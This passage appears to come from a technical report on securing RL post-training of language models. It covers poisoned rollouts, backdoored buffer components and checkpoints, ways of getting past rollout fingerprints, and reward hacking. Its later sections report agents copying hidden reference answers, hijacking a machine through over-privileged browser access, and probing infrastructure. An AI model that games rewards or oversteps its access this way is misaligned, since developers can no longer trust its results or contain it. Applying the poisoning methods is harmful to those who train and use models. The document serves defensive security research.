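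The dishonest share would normally be far smaller than a quarter. Reflection used 8,576 GPUs for rollouts, so a single compromised server with eight of them would supply about 0.1 percent of the samples. The success rates in *Hail to the Thief* are weak evidence of how the attack would perform with that share on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The mechanism still applies, because GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer, regardless of model size.

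Some of the missing conditions can still arise. An intruder who can write to the buffer can alter rollouts from every worker, and a supplier of rented GPUs may run a large part of the rollout pool. Having one worker generate all the attempts at a task is efficient because it processes the prompt only once, but that worker then controls the whole group, as the dishonest participant did in the harder of the two arrangements. Splitting each group across workers under different control loses some of that efficiency but prevents any one of them from controlling the whole comparison.

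### A compromised buffer component

Checking samples as they enter the buffer does not help if the buffer's own code is malicious. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) replaced the rollout buffer in a training program with a version that altered observations and rewards under certain conditions. Policies trained with it acquired a backdoor, meaning they behaved normally until a particular input appeared. In this scenario, the adversary never enters the training system, because the developer downloads the component from a public source and installs it.

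Retraining, a common remedy for a backdoor, fails if the component that poisoned the first run is still in the pipeline, even if the developer discards the weights and changes the model's architecture. Vyas and colleagues point out that developers seldom inspect or modify such components, partly because small changes to reinforcement learning code can badly hurt performance.

The experiments used six Atari games and small control agents that choose moves from screen images. The buffer in that software could change what the agent saw before the agent acted. In a large language model run, the policy generates text on the rollout workers before the buffer receives it. The study is therefore good evidence that a trusted component can make a backdoor persist through retraining, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a language model.

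Because the workers are separate from the buffer, signatures can also protect against a malicious buffer. If each worker signs its rollouts, the grader signs its scores, and the learner verifies both signatures when it takes a batch, the buffer can't change rollouts or scores undetected. It can still drop rollouts or deliver them twice, so the learner also needs a count of what the workers sent. This assumes that the code on the workers and the learner is sound.

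Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported in November that two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, contained code that stole access credentials as soon as Python started. The code did not target training data, but code that runs with a component's permissions can read or change whatever that component handles.

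### Combining updates from many parties

Researchers studied dishonest contributors long before language models used reinforcement learning. Much of that work concerns federated learning, in which many parties train a model on their own data and send only their proposed changes to a central server, which combines them. If five parties propose to change one weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, the mean is 10.8 and the median is 1.0. A robust aggregation rule works like the median, in that one extreme value has little effect on the result.

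Fang, Wang and Gong found in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that such rules can still fail. They simulated 30 agents, nine of them malicious, on small control tasks. In a simulated moon landing, the malicious agents cut the score of a median rule from 219.3 to −33.3. On a pole-balancing task, they cut the score of a rule designed for federated reinforcement learning from 500 to 101.4.

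The paper's defense divides the agents into groups, five by default. Each group trains its own policy with a robust rule, and the trained policies vote on every action. This defense restored the score on the pole task to 500 under the same attack.

The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the test results. For tasks with a fixed list of actions, the winning action cannot change if the number of malicious agents is at most about half the gap between its votes and the runner-up's. Five groups that all agree can therefore tolerate two malicious agents. For continuous actions, such as how hard to push, the theorem only limits how far the action can shift. This limit holds if the number of malicious agents is below half the number of groups, which again means two out of 30.

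This condition is much stricter than an honest majority of agents. The proof counts a whole group as lost if it contains one malicious agent, and nine malicious agents could easily be spread over all five groups. The method still worked in tests with 30 and even 40 percent malicious agents, but much of the protection came from the robust rule inside each group. The system remained vulnerable when the groups used plain averaging instead.

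Little of this transfers directly to a frontier run. Five separate policies would multiply the compute needed for training, and all five would have to run for every action afterwards. Gensyn describes a more basic obstacle, which is that robust aggregation looks for outliers among numerical updates, while parties in decentralised GRPO exchange text. Rollout workers in a closed cluster also send text to a learner that computes the update itself, and there is no obvious way to take the median of several pieces of text.

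### Tasks and checkpoints from outside

Some of the inputs that shape a rollout exist before the training run starts. The tasks, with their reference answers and unit tests, may come from public collections, and another team or company may have trained the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on attacks that reach coding agents through the post-training supply chain, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine.

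A bad checkpoint matters to a reinforcement learning run because a backdoor can survive later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1 percent poisoned. Each model then went through clean post-training to become a command-line agent, and the backdoor survived. In tests meant to activate it, the largest model produced the attacker's command about 92 percent of the time, and larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

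The chance of success in a single attempt could be far lower than that figure. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers drew 32 answers for each test prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. The report also gives a rate of 0.0 percent for accidental activation on ordinary requests, so a developer who tested the model in the usual way would have seen nothing wrong.

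In that study, reinforcement learning failed to remove a backdoor, but it can also strengthen one. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned example answers in the supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave the models a slight tendency to consult an outside service that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in at most 0.2 percent of cases. After reinforcement learning with clean data, a clean reward function and an untouched training loop, it succeeded in 40 to 98 percent of cases on inputs like those in training, and in 13 to 30 percent on held-out tests.

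Ordinary reward optimization explains the rise, because the service could give correct answers. Rollouts that consulted it scored better than the model's own attempts, so the update reinforced consulting it. The answers could also leave biases, such as a preference for certain brands, that persisted when the model made no tool calls. Checks for tampering in the buffer would have found nothing, because every rollout in such a run comes from the real policy on an uncompromised worker, gets an accurate score, and is stored unaltered. Blocking outgoing connections would have cut off the service.

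A developer can inspect a checkpoint for backdoors before the run begins, but the inspection gives only limited confidence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Examining the weights may work better. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changes to fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a backdoored one, and that frontier AI agents can identify such anomalous edits. Backdoors that come from training data are different because training changes weights throughout the model.

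In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published joint guidance on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems, together with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance covers three main risks, which are weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, and recommends controls for four phases of the AI life cycle. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the guidance.

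The first two risks correspond closely to outside task sets and altered rollouts. Data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives, is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the data are supposed to change because the policy that generates them is changing. An alarm designed for a fixed dataset would go off constantly, and slow poisoning could be mistaken for the normal effects of learning.

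### Provenance, filters and quotas

A signed record of provenance lets the learner reject rollouts that come from unknown machines, use the wrong policy version or belong to unscheduled tasks. It also lets investigators trace a bad sample to its source and remove all other samples from that source. These checks are unreliable if an attacker can use the signing keys. In June 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked the publishing credentials of an automated build system and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with supply-chain integrity signatures attached. A compromised rollout worker that holds its own key could sign poisoned samples in the same way.

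Filters check a sample's content instead of its label. They catch crude insertions, as the judge did in *Hail to the Thief*, but subtler material gets past them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a Claude model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still made a small research model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data that has little effect by itself can create a backdoor once clean, contrasting data is added.

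A filter that reads one rollout at a time would miss such an effect even if it judged every rollout correctly, because the harm depends on what else is in the training set. Filters also raise many false alarms. In the study of amplified backdoors, about 21 of every 22 alarms from language models acting as auditors were false (a precision of 4.5 percent). At the scale of Reflection's run, nobody could investigate more than a small fraction of the alarms.

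Quotas limit the damage from false or poisoned samples even if the operator cannot detect them. The operator caps the share of each batch that may come from one worker, supplier or task collection. Quotas suit a closed cluster because the operator assigns the identities, so an outsider cannot register a hundred new ones. The right cap is hard to choose. Mixed groups in *Hail to the Thief* resisted a very small dishonest share, but the pretraining backdoor still had some effect when only 0.0005 percent of the data was poisoned. Pretraining differs too much from reinforcement learning for that figure to apply directly, but the result makes any fixed quota hard to defend as safe. A cap on each source's share of the high-scoring answers in a group would be tighter than a cap on its share of the samples.

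### Comparing workers and keeping the evidence

An operator can send the same tasks to several workers and compare the results. Honest workers give different answers because the policy samples tokens at random, so the operator has to average over many rollouts and compare workers on score, length, and the gap between their recorded probabilities and the learner's. This might catch the overlong answers that defeated both defences in *Hail to the Thief*. A single long answer isn't suspicious, but a worker whose correct answers averaged twice the length of everyone else's would stand out.

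An unusual score alone is weak evidence that a sample is false or poisoned. Blagoev and colleagues argue against discarding answers with outlying rewards, because early in training the policy most needs to learn from rare correct answers. Comparing workers with one another also fails when they all have the same fault. A poisoned checkpoint or malicious library installed on every worker shifts all their averages together, so the operator needs an outside reference, such as results from the same tasks run on an older, separately stored version of the software.

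The operator needs to keep the samples because any of these checks may miss something. If someone discovers a backdoor months after the run, investigators can search for the rollouts that introduced it only if copies exist. Storage is affordable. The largest call to a grader in Alibaba's system was 5.2 megabytes. At that size, 100 million rollouts would fill about 520 terabytes, roughly the space of 520 copies of Beam's weights, and most rollouts are smaller.

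Tools for searching such an archive are at an early stage. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) reports a method that identified a planted trait from the training data, even though the trait was subtle and spread across many documents. Its controlled testbed had both poisoned and clean datasets, but an investigator after a real incident may have no clean set to compare with.

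The archive should record the batches as the learner used them, since samples can change between the first check and the update. It should also keep each rollout's signature, score, policy version and source. An intruder who can rewrite the buffer could probably rewrite an archive under the same account, so the archive should be kept in storage where the run can add files but not change or delete them.

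## Checking that a rollout came from the right model

A signature lets investigators trace a rollout to the worker that sent it, but it does not show which model generated the text. A supplier might have run a cheaper model, or an intruder might have swapped the weights. A worker might also have missed an update by accident, without anyone noticing. The operator therefore needs to know whether the worker ran the correct weights on the assigned prompt with the specified sampling settings.

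*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turns this question into a statistical test of whether harmless numerical noise could explain the differences between the worker's output and a trusted machine's. The test relies on a specification that fixes the weights, numerical precision, random seed and sampling settings, including the temperature (which controls how random the choice of token is) and limits that exclude unlikely tokens. In reinforcement learning, the specification must also include the policy version, because the weights change with every update.

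Workers can deviate from a specification without malice. Karvonen and colleagues cite two cases from ordinary model serving in 2025. Some companies that hosted the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference version on coarse measures of tool use. At Anthropic, a bug that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen went undetected for weeks.

### Why exact comparison fails

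The simplest check, rerunning the prompt on a trusted machine and comparing the results bit by bit, fails because machines correctly running the same model can produce different results. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

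A GPU running a model adds up thousands of products to compute each value. The order of the additions affects rounding, and it depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces most of the variation to batch size. A server processes many requests together, and its kernels split their sums differently for large and small batches. The same request can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier.

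Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, set to choose the most likely token every time, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ by a token, later tokens can differ too, because the model continues from its own text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this variation is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

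A cryptographic hash of the model's internal values would fail for the same reason. Mathematical proofs of correct computation are far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that one such system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 days to check the proof.

### How TOPLOC works

TOPLOC comes mainly from Prime Intellect, a company that organises decentralised training. In TOPLOC, the worker sends a small fingerprint of the model's internal values with the text it generates. A trusted validator then recomputes those values and checks them against the fingerprint, allowing for rounding differences.

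The fingerprint is based on the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces for each token. The model uses this list to calculate the probabilities of the next token. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 values. Every 32 tokens, the worker keeps the 128 values with the largest magnitude and their positions in the list.

Rounding distorts large values less than small ones, because small values are often left over when two nearly equal numbers cancel out. Ong and colleagues recomputed the hidden states at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers and compared their exponents, which set the scale of floating-point numbers, with the originals. The exponent matched exactly for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest values, but for only 91.5 percent of all 4,096.

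Storing each position and its value directly would take six bytes, or 768 bytes for 128 pairs. TOPLOC instead stores a polynomial that passes through all the points. Suppose there were only two points, with value 5 at position 1 and value 9 at position 3. Both lie on the line y = 2x + 3, so the worker could send just the coefficients 2 and 3. The validator finds the positions itself and evaluates the line there to recover the values. A polynomial through 128 points has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a modulus, like the hours on a clock, which avoids further rounding.

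The proof takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full hidden states. It keeps only one token in 32 and 128 of 4,096 values, and each of these reductions cuts the size by a factor of 32.

The validator then feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model. Like the learner, it already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens in one parallel pass. According to Karvonen and colleagues, such a pass often has three to five times the throughput of generation.

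The validator takes its own 128 largest values from this pass and compares them with the worker's. It counts the exponents that differ. Where the exponents match, it calculates the mean and median difference in the mantissa, the part of the number that holds its digits. With the usual 16-bit numbers, it rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, if the mean difference exceeds 10, or if the median difference exceeds 8.

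Ong and colleagues set these limits by measuring honest and dishonest runs. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, even across different GPUs and different implementations of the model's attention layers. Runs with instructions secretly added to the prompt had at least 67, even when the addition was a short instruction to praise tacos, and runs with a substituted model had at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. Because the limits came from the same measurements, the perfect score shows that the groups were far apart but is weaker evidence of error rates on new hardware or models. For a 13-billion-parameter model, making the proof added 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

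The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was much smaller, and Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes from further training are significantly harder to detect. The difficulty of detecting slight changes matters most here, because the wrong model in a reinforcement learning run is often a slightly older version of the right one.

### INTELLECT-2 and its untrusted workers

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in INTELLECT-2, the first reinforcement learning run to train a 32-billion-parameter model with rollout workers that anyone could supply. The company trusted the learner, the validators and the servers that passed on new weights, but none of the workers, some of which could be consumer GPUs (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025).

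Workers uploaded their rollouts in files, and validators checked a random selection. The learner read only accepted files. If a file failed, its worker paid a penalty and was removed from the pool. Workers did not know which rollouts would be checked, so cheating on any of them was risky. If validators checked one file in ten, a worker that submitted 20 bad files would escape detection about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). This deters someone who runs a cheaper model to save money, because saving much requires cheating on many files. It is less of a deterrent to an adversary who needs only a few poisoned samples.

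The validators also ran several simpler checks:

- An answer had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-text token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. Long answers cost more to generate, so a worker has a reason to cut them short.
- The probabilities of the chosen tokens had to follow the pattern expected of the right model. If a smaller model picks the tokens, a second cluster appears near zero.
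- The tasks had to match a seed calculated from the worker's address, the training step and the number of files it had already submitted for that step. This kept workers from choosing easy tasks.
- Reported numbers had to lie within set bounds, and the file had to load without errors.

Making the proofs slowed the workers by about 1 percent. In the run with shorter answers, verification typically finished within a minute, while a training step took about 22 minutes. The checks were therefore fast enough for routine use, at least at this scale.

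The rewards had weaker protection. Workers ran the unit tests for programming tasks on their own machines, and the published check on reported rewards only tests whether they are within bounds. A worker that reported a reward of 1 for a failed program would pass that check. The learner recomputed all the token probabilities because those from vLLM were not numerically stable, and this also kept workers from distorting the probability ratio by reporting false ones.

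### Where fingerprints fall short

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar network that pays people to supply rollouts. Its fingerprint is half the size of TOPLOC's. For each token that the validator challenges, the worker takes the 32 largest values of the hidden state and sorts them into coarse ranges on a logarithmic scale. It multiplies each result by a random number that the validator also knows, and sends the sum as a four-byte number. The validator accepts a sum close to the one it computes itself, with more tolerance for later tokens because rounding errors build up.

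A random guess has at most a 0.16 percent chance of passing at one token. The validator challenges 16 tokens, so Templar Research puts the difficulty of forging a full proof at about 148 bits, a level comparable with modern cryptography. That calculation assumes the forger guesses at random, so it doesn't measure how well the check distinguishes two closely related models.

Workers on the live network found two ways around the check. Some generated text with a smaller model and used the right model only to compute the hidden states afterwards. Others altered the first few tokens of an answer to leak the solution. Answers then became much shorter because the model no longer had to reason. Both methods passed the check because the fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, not that it chose the tokens. TOPLOC has the same limit. Karvonen and colleagues call such a fingerprint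 a proof of "reconstructability".

Templar Research responded by checking the probabilities of the chosen tokens, over the whole answer and separately at its start. The check relies mainly on the tenth percentile of these probabilities, since tampering produces more tokens to which the right model assigns very low probability. Honest rollouts sometimes fail this check, so the network bans a worker only if many of its samples fail. If a fingerprint fails, the network bans the worker immediately for about two hours.

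The network also trains on rollouts while validators are still checking them. Templar Research argues that a dishonest worker could affect only one window of about six minutes, and reports that training remained stable. Stable training does not rule out poisoning, however, because a planted phrase can persist in the model after its source is gone.

### Fixing the seed

DiFR closes much of the gap by checking token choices directly. The most common sampling method adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the highest total. If the worker and the validator share a random seed, they add the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token.

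Suppose the model scores "Paris" at 5.0 and "Lyon" at 4.0, and the seed adds 0.2 to Paris and 1.5 to Lyon. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so an honest worker returns "Lyon". If the worker returns "Paris", the gap is 0.3. Rounding can explain small gaps, but seldom large ones. The validator averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of known honest machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this method, Token-DiFR, on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98 percent of tokens matched between honest machines. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly identified models whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Detecting a cache compressed to 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The standard score failed to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on the largest model when the honest machines included different types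 of GPU. It did detect the rise when the validator's hardware and software matched the worker's.

The second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the hidden state into a fingerprint by multiplying it by a random matrix. It detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens, but like TOPLOC, it does not check how tokens were sampled.

| Method | What the worker sends | Size | Checks who chose the tokens |
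|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 128 largest hidden values, every 32 tokens | 8 bytes per token | No |
| grail proof | One number summarising the 32 largest values | 4 bytes per challenged token | No |
| Activation-DiFR | A random projection of the hidden state | From under 1 to 30 bytes per token, depending on the hardware and accuracy required | No |
| Token-DiFR | Nothing beyond the text | None | Yes, with a shared seed |

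Shared seeds suit reinforcement learning because the operator can assign one to each rollout. A worker that inserted a sentence or ran a smaller model would then produce tokens that the correct model would not have sampled with that seed. Token-DiFR needs thousands of tokens to detect subtle changes, so it is better for checking a worker across many rollouts than for checking a single short one.

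### Why honest rollouts look foreign to the learner

The learner recomputes token probabilities anyway, which suggests an even cheaper check: compare its numbers with the worker's. The difficulty is that the two normally disagree slightly, which is known as the training-inference mismatch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to differences in kernels, order of addition and precision. For one token, the gap is

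δ = log(learner's probability) − log(worker's probability)

The gaps add up over a long answer, even when nobody has changed anything. A worker samples from its own probabilities, so it more often picks tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the learner does, and δ is negative on average. If the average is −0.0001, a 10,000-token answer accumulates a gap of −1, which means the learner assigns the whole answer about 37 percent of the probability that the worker did.

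*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists causes other than rounding, including staleness and converting text back into different tokens. A worker can also accidentally report the wrong probability if it excludes unlikely tokens before sampling but reports the probabilities from before the exclusion.

The mismatch can make training collapse. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 300 steps with ordinary software. Training began to collapse around step 220, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3 to 2.2 percent. With the same recipe and no mismatch, the model kept improving. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, relays a case from the company Fireworks in which the reward collapsed around step 20. The divergence between worker and learner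 was about 0.013, roughly 60 times the median in Reflection's run.

In Jiang's 50-step experiment, removing the mismatch produced no meaningful gain in reward. This is compatible with the collapse Zhu and colleagues reported, which came much later in training. The results also mean that an operator cannot assume sabotage when a run collapses.

For verification, the size of the mismatch matters more than its effect on training. Zhu and colleagues found that the typical gap on a token was 65 to 96 percent as large as the change from one update. A check loose enough to accept every token from the current policy would therefore often accept a token from the previous version. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), which uses the grail proof with 7-billion-parameter models, states that workers cannot submit rollouts from outdated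 checkpoints. This claim is plausible for a checkpoint many updates old but doubtful for one a single update behind. A validator that runs the same software as the workers has less noise to allow for, and averaging over many tokens would also help.

### Making the two engines agree exactly

Most developers accept the mismatch and correct for it. *FP8-RL* (2026) surveys the common methods, including limiting the weight of tokens with large gaps and replaying the worker's choice of experts, as Beam does. These methods can stabilize training, but the two sets of numbers still differ.

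Other teams have tried to remove the differences. Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and its 1,000 test answers were then all identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, another widely used program for running language models. In November 2025, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reported an open training run in which worker and learner agreed to the last bit. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reported the same agreement when the worker split the model over four GPUs and the learner did not split it.

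The cost has fallen quickly:

| System | Date | Model size | Time compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines kernels (generation only) | September 2025 | 8 billion | 1.6 times |
| vLLM with TorchTitan | November 2025 | 1.7 billion | 2.4 times |
| IsoExec | August 2026 | 35 billion | 1.25 times |
| UniMatch | November 2026 | 30 and 35 billion | 0.98 to 1.04 times |

The figures come from different tests, so they show a trend but not a ranking. Zhu and colleagues' system, UniMatch, avoids most of the slowdown because it doesn't force both sides to add numbers in the same order. Where possible, each GPU computes complete results, so there are no partial results to add. Elsewhere, UniMatch converts partial results to whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Zhu and colleagues measured training throughput losses of up to 91 percent in systems that fix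 the order, and report that developers use those systems mainly for debugging.

Exact agreement would make verification much simpler. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a validator could then run the model once and test for equality. An old policy version or a subtle change could not be mistaken for noise. This works only if the validator uses the same software on the same type of GPU, so it suits a laboratory's own cluster better than a network of volunteers' machines.

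Asynchronous training complicates even an exact check. Because rollouts can be stale, a validator has to keep older versions of the weights. In Beam, a single rollout can span several versions, so the validator would also have to replay the switches between them or check only the parts that one version produced from start to finish.

IsoExec adds a check before the worker generates any text. The worker and learner each hash a list of every setting that can affect rounding, and the software compares the hashes. This detects a worker with the wrong kernel installed. A compromised worker could still report the expected hash while running something else, which is the problem attestation addresses.

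### Genuine text in a harmful sample

A perfect check would establish only that certain weights produced certain tokens after a certain context. This would stop an adversary from planting a phrase in the working or submitting a smaller model's answers. But several other parts of the sample could still be false, so a verified rollout isn't necessarily safe to train on.

The validator has to take the prompt, including any hidden instructions placed before the task, from the operator's own records. If it recomputes the answer from the prompt in the rollout file instead, it will accept an answer that the right model gave to the wrong prompt. INTELLECT-2 and grail both avoid this by independently working out which task the worker should have received.

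Inference checks do not detect falsified tool results. In an agentic task, much of the context comes from sandboxes, as text such as test results or web pages. The validator feeds the same text into its own copy of the model, so if someone falsified that text, the model's response to it is still genuine and every fingerprint matches. Each turn of a long task can bring in more of this unchecked text.

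None of the fingerprints depends on the reward, so they can't be used to check it. Templar Research's validators instead recompute the reward and compare it with the worker's. This is practical for short mathematics problems, but takes far more computation when scoring requires building a software project and running its tests.

**Missing samples.** If the policy can solve a task by two methods and a worker discards most of the rollouts that use one of them, the update strengthens the other, even though every remaining rollout is genuine and correctly scored. Assigned seeds help the operator detect this, because it knows which attempts should exist and can look for gaps. They also keep a worker from generating many answers and submitting only the ones it prefers. Honest workers lose rollouts too, through crashes, timeouts and staleness limits, so the operator has to check whether the missing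 rollouts differ from the rest.

A backdoor in the starting checkpoint would pass too, because a rollout that shows it came from exactly the right model.

### Checks for a closed cluster

A laboratory that runs its own workers could use nearly all of these checks, and some would be easier than on an open network. It controls the scheduler, so it can assign prompts and seeds, and it has the weights that Token-DiFR and the fingerprints require. It can also match the validator's hardware to the workers'. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, matched hardware made even the smallest deviations detectable. Checks on task assignment, rollout endings and file format need no model.

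Replaying a sample of rollouts would also take little compute. If a parallel pass is three to five times as fast as generation, replaying 1 percent of rollouts takes 0.2 to 0.33 percent of the generation compute, or about 17 to 29 of Reflection's 8,576 rollout GPUs. The validators should run under separate credentials, because otherwise an intruder who took over the workers could probably alter the checks too.

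Reliability is probably the strongest argument for checking rollouts this way in a closed cluster. A laboratory has less reason than Prime Intellect to expect cheating, but its workers can still load the wrong weights or sample incorrectly, as Anthropic's serving bug showed. The same replay would also expose an intruder who had swapped the model on a few machines.

No closed laboratory appears to have said publicly that it checks its rollout workers with fingerprints or shared seeds. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, write that their methods let model providers verify their own traffic, but they don't report that any company does so in training. Reflection's published measure of the divergence between workers and learner is the closest to such a check. Reflection tracked it for the run as a whole, but calculating it separately for each worker could also reveal a machine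 with badly wrong weights.

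## Protecting the reward

A rollout can pass every check on its origin and still carry a false score, for any of three reasons. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list. First, the grader may be wrong. If every test uses a list that is already in order, a function that returns its input unchanged will pass. Second, the grader may be a learned reward model that an adversary poisoned by mislabelling some of its training examples. Third, an intruder may alter the score in the rollout buffer, changing a sound grader's 0 to a 1.

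Signing scores or rerunning the same grader can reveal an altered score, but not a wrong or poisoned grader, which would produce the same false score again with a valid signature. To detect a bad grader, the developer needs better tests, a person who reads the answers, or a second grader built from different data.

### The effect of one false score

In the four-answer example, mistakenly scoring one wrong answer 1 raised its advantage from −0.58 to +1 and cut the right answer's from +1.73 to +1. The opposite error does less harm here. If the grader mistakenly gives the right answer 0, all four scores are 0 and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from these answers rather than learning to favor a wrong one.

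False passes have the strongest effect on tasks that the policy cannot solve. A group in which every answer fails normally leaves the policy unchanged. If one of its n answers gets a false 1, the mean is 1/n and the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n, so the advantage of that answer is

A = (1 − 1/n) / (√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1)

When pass/fail rewards are normalized by the group's mean and standard deviation, a single false pass among otherwise failed answers gets an advantage of 1.73 in a group of four and 3.87 in a group of 16. Generating more attempts per task therefore increases the effect of a single false pass on training. Broken or impossible tasks are a security problem as well as a waste of compute, because only a false pass can earn a reward on them.

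Random grading errors are less dangerous than systematic ones. Errors unrelated to an answer's content favour no particular behaviour and partly cancel out over many groups. Some researchers have argued from experiments that training can tolerate double-digit error rates. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested such claims by introducing systematic errors into an exact grader. Whether the claims held depended on how finely the reward was graded and how robust the optimizer was. Errors that an adversary introduces, or that the policy has learned to provoke, are systematic.

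### When reward hacking crosses a boundary

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns reward in a way the developer did not intend. In 2024, Anthropic used the term "specification gaming" for the wider problem of models that satisfy the letter of their training but not its spirit.

If a policy passes a sorting test by returning an unsorted list, it has hacked the reward without touching anything it shouldn't, and a better test would fix that. Reward hacking becomes a security failure when the policy does it through the grader's own files, process or inputs. The policy might interfere with the program that runs the tests, write text that misleads a judge model, or edit the tests themselves, in which case improving them wouldn't help.

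*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. The researchers also ran a true evaluation that the model could not change, and they counted a solution as reward hacking if it passed the model's version of the test but failed the true one. They put correct solutions with an overwritten test in a separate category. Comparing the score with a true one would not detect the overwriting in these rollouts, because the score is correct, but rewarding them still makes the model more likely to overwrite tests.

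*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent across 13 models in a benchmark by Thaman, which offers agents shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72 percent of the hacking episodes in Thaman's work. MIRI also reports, citing several sources, that a single exploit now involves more steps and more complex ones. Environments with deliberate shortcuts are useful for comparing models, but they can't show how often exploits occur in a real training run.

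### What OpenAI found in its training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It had reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs in millions of rollouts, including some from the training runs that produced the models involved. Cheating had earned rewards in those runs and became more common as training went on.

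One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It was allowed to send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. A flaw in this interface gave it access to the library itself, and it copied the reference answer into its submission. The submission earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. The boundary around the reference answer had failed, and a grader that checked only the submission would have missed the copying because it would have found a perfect match.

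Another agent had to set the update time of a post on a local test site, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had excessive privileges, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. This also met the grader's criteria for success.

OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased during one of the runs. Probing was most common when expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. Most cheating was simpler, and the vast majority of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

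The published trend covers part of a single run. OpenAI measured it with monitors that read the model's reasoning, so a change in how openly the model described its plans could affect the measurement. The trend and the rewarded examples are still good evidence that training can strengthen probing, but we can infer little from them about how common probing is elsewhere.

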